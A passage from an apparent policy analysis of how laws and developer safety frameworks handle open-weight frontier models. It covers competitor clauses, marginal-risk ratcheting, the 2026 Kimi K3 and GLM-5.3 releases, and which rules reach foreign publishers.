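Companies are willing to bring such cases. In July 2026 xAI sued to overturn Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, and an article on Masnick and Gellis's blog supported the suit because it considered the ban far too broad. But the government can win. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, which The Nation (2025) saw as very good news for AI regulation. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

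None of this stops a developer from choosing to withhold a model. The First Amendment restricts governments, so it can't require a company to publish anything or prevent it from keeping a promise not to release a model.

### Disclosure laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers write safety frameworks and reports, so the laws raise a free-speech question whether or not weights are speech. American courts usually let governments require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts about their products if the burden is reasonable. They are stricter when a law makes a company express opinions on contested subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. It reached a similar conclusion about another California law that made websites assess whether they might expose children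 to harmful content.

Test results and incident reports are close to plain facts, so the parts of SB 53 that cover them look safe from a First Amendment challenge. A framework is more exposed because it explains how a company judges catastrophic risk. But California can argue convincingly that these risks include weapons and cyberattacks, not just lawful opinions, and that the state isn't dictating a view because each developer sets its own thresholds. That freedom makes the law easier to defend, though it also lets a company write itself a weak framework. The ban on misleading statements should be safer still, since the First Amendment gives little protection to deceptive commercial claims.

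### Can legislators narrow an exemption?

An exemption in a statute or regulation is much easier to change than a constitutional right. The EU's exemption has excluded models with systemic risk from the start, which shows that legislators can write a limited exemption but is weak evidence that they could narrow a generous one later. A better example of later narrowing is the 2020 American rule that extended controls to published files for making guns, though the people who shared those files had far less political influence than the companies that signed the July letter.

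Supporters of restraint may also have to accept an exemption to pass any law at all. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. The final compromise exempted open developers from only some paperwork, which was a good trade for safety. The evidence from California is mixed. Open developers campaigned against SB 1047, which made only small allowances for them, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no open-source exemption, but that law requires much less of developers and doesn't cover most open ones.

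The details of an exemption therefore matter more than whether a law has one. An exemption that covers only models too weak to cause a catastrophe reduces safety very little and may win votes. But one that covers every published model, like the one in American export law, will exempt more dangerous models as the technology improves. Legislators could limit that risk by making an exemption expire after a few years unless they renew it. Its defenders would then have to win a vote to keep it, rather than just block a repeal.

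## Do the rules hold when a rival publishes comparable weights?

Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. After that, a developer that keeps withholding its own weights gives up as much as before but prevents much less harm. Some rules have a competitor clause for this situation. Under the others, the developer has to keep following a rule that now seems to achieve little.

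### What the competitor clauses allow

Anthropic's clause became much easier to satisfy after 2023. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic would consider "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. Anthropic would consult governments before acting and make its case publicly as far as possible. A rival company publishing a dangerous model would not normally have counted as such an emergency.

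The 2023 policy also set the baseline for measuring risk. Anthropic could relax its safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but the policy excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered the much more likely event that another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and that this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, reasoning that its contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

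Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. This fairly describes the 2024 text, but the 2023 emergency clause was much narrower.

Anthropic removed its duty to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, so it no longer needs an exception to that duty. Rivals' behaviour now determines whether Anthropic has to delay at all. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets conditions for going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high and the company's case rests partly on marginal risk. Anthropic must then use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These conditions would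 make the reasoning easier to criticize, but would not stop a release. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its commitments about competitors apply.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has a more carefully limited clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when it appeared. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

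The last condition is easy to meet for hosted models. If a rival has published weights whose safeguards anyone can remove, almost any working filter is more protective. But it makes it hard for OpenAI to use the clause to publish its own weights, since users could remove those safeguards too.

OpenAI can also take a rival's release into account without invoking the clause. Its internal advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this affects the decision, so outsiders could easily miss it.

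OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Its rules for accepting and mitigating risk make no allowance for less careful competitors. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model. For one tier of biological and chemical danger, the framework measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. A rival's 2026 release can't change that baseline, though OpenAI could still rewrite the document.

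The EU code's provision on "similarly safe or safer" models is narrower than a competitor clause. It can spare a company an outside evaluation if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already met the code's requirements. The company could not rely on a rival's model that nobody has assessed properly or that failed its assessment. By contrast, the withdrawn US rule on exporting weights exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, whether or not the open model was safe.

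SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no competitor clause, and a developer can't cite a rival's model to exclude a danger from the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The developer could still write a competitor clause into its own framework, and the state would then enforce a framework that contained the exception.

| Text | What a rival must do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
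| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Threaten imminent global catastrophe | Substantially loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 | Pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | Lower its required safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, since February 2026 | Have a comparable model, or be about to | Go ahead, unless every such rival can make a strong case that it has contained the danger |
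| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Produce a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards but keep them stronger than the rival's |
| EU Code of Practice | Produce a model that meets the code's requirements | Skip outside evaluation of a model that is no more dangerous |
| US weights rule (withdrawn) | Publish a more powerful model | Export closed weights without the licence |
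| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No provision | No change |

### How marginal-risk reasoning can ratchet

If a developer compares its model only with what is already available, each release makes the next one look safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year that someone will cause a catastrophe using existing tools. Three developers promise not to publish any model that adds more than two percentage points to that risk. If they release their models one after another, they could raise the risk to 7% without any of them breaking the promise.

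| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added risk the developer measures | Added risk compared with the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Model B | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Model C | 4% | 4.5% | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |

All three developers keep their promise, yet the total risk more than quadruples. The measured addition falls each time because the earlier models raised the baseline. If the developers had all compared their models with the original 1% baseline, only the first could have released its model.

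The order of release also matters. Model C would have broken the limit if it had come first, so its developer gains from waiting for less dangerous models to come out. And a limit on each release does not limit the total. If *n* developers each add the full two points:

total risk = 1% + (2 × *n*) percentage points

After three such releases the risk is 7%, and after ten it is 21%.

The ratchet is worse if developers can count releases that have not happened yet. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and releasing either one would add three points to the risk. Each expects the other to publish and concludes that its own release will add almost nothing, so both publish. Both forecasts come true, but the risk is three points higher than if both had held back. Anthropic's 2024 clause left room for this reasoning because it covered a rival that was about to cross a threshold.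 OpenAI's clause is better on this point because it requires the company to confirm what the rival has done.

The argument for marginal-risk reasoning is that it correctly measures the effect of a single decision. Once model A is public, withholding an equally capable model does not take A away from anyone. It may deprive researchers and businesses of a safer alternative, and the careful developer loses customers and influence. By the time model C is ready, its developer can prevent only half a point of risk by withholding it, which may not justify a large sacrifice.

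A rival's release is a strong argument for relaxing the rules when the rival has already published weights that are just as dangerous. The argument is much weaker when the rival only offers hosted access, because it can still add filters or withdraw the model. The models also have to pose a comparable level of the specific danger at issue. A rival's high score on general coding tests is not evidence that its model would be equally useful to someone making a pathogen.

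But a rule should also influence later decisions. If developers expect everyone to follow the first release, each has less reason to hold back and more reason to be first. A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's 2021 one, keeps each release from raising the baseline for the next. However, it may require a developer to keep restricting a model long after equivalent weights are public. A cap on total risk would address the problem more directly, but nobody can measure that total with much confidence, and there is no agreement on how to divide it among developers.

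### How close were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3?

Two Chinese releases tested these rules in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that the model had 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web interfaces, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several coding and agent tests at roughly 40% lower cost.

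Govrin runs an AI start-up and argues that companies and governments should control their own AI, so he has some reason to stress how good open models are. GPT-5.5 was also no longer OpenAI's best model, since the company had launched GPT-5.6 to a small group a month earlier. The tests are good evidence that K3 was close to the frontier in coding, but they reveal little about biological or chemical weapons.

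Some of K3's ability may also come from closed models. In February Anthropic accused Moonshot of training Kimi on 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If that is true, hosted access to Claude helped create the open rival, and keeping Claude's weights private protected less of its capability than it seemed to.

The evidence on GLM-5.3 is more relevant to safety because testers measured a dangerous skill directly. Z.ai released the model on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.3 to be the best at cyber tasks of the open-weight models it evaluated, but about four months behind the leading American models.

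Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had kept from the public in April. Each made 410 attempts to exploit software flaws from start to finish:

GLM-5.3: 50 ÷ 410 ≈ 12.2%

Claude Mythos Preview: 56 ÷ 410 ≈ 13.7%

A gap of six successes could be due to chance. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Anthropic ran the tests in isolated environments, so the results don't show how either model would perform against a well-defended company.

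Anthropic's restraint therefore kept this level of hacking ability out of general circulation for less than five months. The delay was still useful because the companies with early access could look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. A similar delay would help less against biological weapons, because defences against them take longer to build.

### Did anyone relax a duty in response?

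No developer is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause after either release. Anthropic's policy was still the 8 July version, which predates both sets of weights. On 7 August, eleven days after K3's weights came out, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI tightened security rather than loosening it, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

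This is encouraging but only modest evidence that OpenAI's rule holds under competition. The controls covered how staff developed and tested a private model, a valuable asset that the company had its own reasons to secure. OpenAI was not giving up a planned release of Astra's weights. Outsiders also cannot tell whether its advisory group later took K3 or GLM-5.3 into account when it considered the baseline risk.

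Regulators did not publicly relax a duty in response either. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which delayed duties for high-risk systems, took effect the day Moonshot published K3's weights, but the European Parliament had already voted for it in June. The Commerce Department had restored access to Anthropic's models before K3's weights were available. After K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering new restrictions on Chinese developers.

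If the withdrawn US weights rule had still been in force, the release of K3's weights would have automatically exempted every less powerful closed model from the licence requirement, without any American official having to decide that this was safe.

The dates alone cannot show whether one release caused another, because developers take months to train and test a frontier model. It would be better evidence if a developer named a rival's release as its reason or abandoned a plan it had already announced. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) claims that Z.ai was responding to Washington when it released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, a day after Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Z.ai did advertise access without borders, and the order may have affected its marketing or choice of date. But Z.ai must have trained the model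 before the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no direct evidence of the company's intentions.

In August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, partly to compete with Chinese open models. This is the clearest case of a developer responding to rivals' open releases. But Meta was returning to its earlier practice of publishing weights, and its framework permits open releases, so the promise may not have loosened any written rule. One such decision is also not enough to show that open releases set off a chain of others.

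In October, after the GLM-5.3 release, China's government proposed tighter controls on cyber technology exports. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and did not name the model, so here too the timing is weak evidence of a link.

The most important relaxation had come earlier, in February, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic was responding to the general pace of competition and to what it expected rivals to do. A company that can rewrite its policy in advance doesn't have to wait for a rival's release and then justify an exception.

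### Which rules reach a foreign publisher?

A safety framework binds only the company that writes it. Moonshot was not one of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, so the pledge gave it no reason to hold K3 back. Z.ai had signed but never produced its framework, and nobody could penalize it for that.

The EU AI Act reaches further because it covers foreign companies that supply the European market. Whether its strictest duties apply to K3 depends mainly on how much compute Moonshot used to train it. Suppose that K3 activates the same share of its weights for each token as DeepSeek's R1, about 5.5%, and that Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

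active weights ≈ 0.055 × 2.8 trillion ≈ 154 billion

6 × 154 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 operations

On these assumptions, the EU would presume that K3 has systemic risk, and Moonshot would have to assess and mitigate it. Fines are hard to collect abroad and a recall can't retrieve downloaded copies, so the Commission's best leverage is its power over European businesses that want to use the model and Moonshot's own wish to sell in Europe.

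SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably not apply, because the estimate is less than a fifth of their 10^26 threshold. A Chinese developer above the threshold could fall within their wording, but California or New York would struggle to enforce a fine against a company with no staff or property in the United States. American developers that have to comply can reasonably complain that their foreign rivals are less constrained, though for now the laws require little more than some disclosure.

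China's government has the most direct authority over both publishers. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that public AI services there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. They take this as evidence that a fast-moving industry can accommodate review before release. That seems right, but Özcan and colleagues found that China's rules focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on testing for unexpected dangerous behaviour. A model can pass this kind of review and still be too dangerous to publish under a Western safety framework. The draft export catalogue could add a check on cyber capabilities.

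### Hosting, distribution and hardware

Governments that cannot control a foreign publisher can still pressure the companies that help people find and run its models. The United States could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove K3, though the order might face a First Amendment challenge. Like an EU recall, removal would mainly affect casual users and large businesses, because others could still download copies from sites abroad.

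Govrin reports that American officials were considering adding Chinese AI developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. Listing a developer could make it harder for it to obtain chips and software for its next model, but would not itself prohibit Americans from downloading the current one. Another option was to issue cybersecurity advisories discouraging regulated businesses from using Chinese models. The advisories could quickly influence banks and hospitals, which worry about their regulators, but would not deter criminals.

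Washington was also sending mixed signals. In the week that Moonshot prepared to publish K3's weights, the United States and the 20 other members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum endorsed open-source AI with strong security. A government can support open models in general and still restrict dangerous ones, but it would have to explain which models count as dangerous.

Restricting the chips that developers use for training works more slowly. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of American chip controls failed, because Chinese models caught up and became popular abroad. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But OpenRouter is one platform, and popularity depends on price as well as ability. The narrowing gap shows that the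 controls did not preserve a large American lead, but Chinese developers might have caught up even sooner without them.

Chips are also necessary for running a published model, and K3 needs a lot of them. If each weight takes up one byte, storing the model requires 2.8 terabytes of fast memory. With data-centre chips that hold 80 gigabytes each:

2,800 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 35 chips

Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce this to 18 chips, not counting working memory. Most individuals would have to rent the hardware or use a company that hosts the model, and those companies can check their customers and block dangerous requests. Their choices affect how a model behaves, and Govrin describes two providers whose filters produced a 15-point difference in behaviour from identical GLM weights. But a well-funded group could buy 18 chips or rent them under a false name, and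 smaller models trained on K3's answers would need fewer chips.
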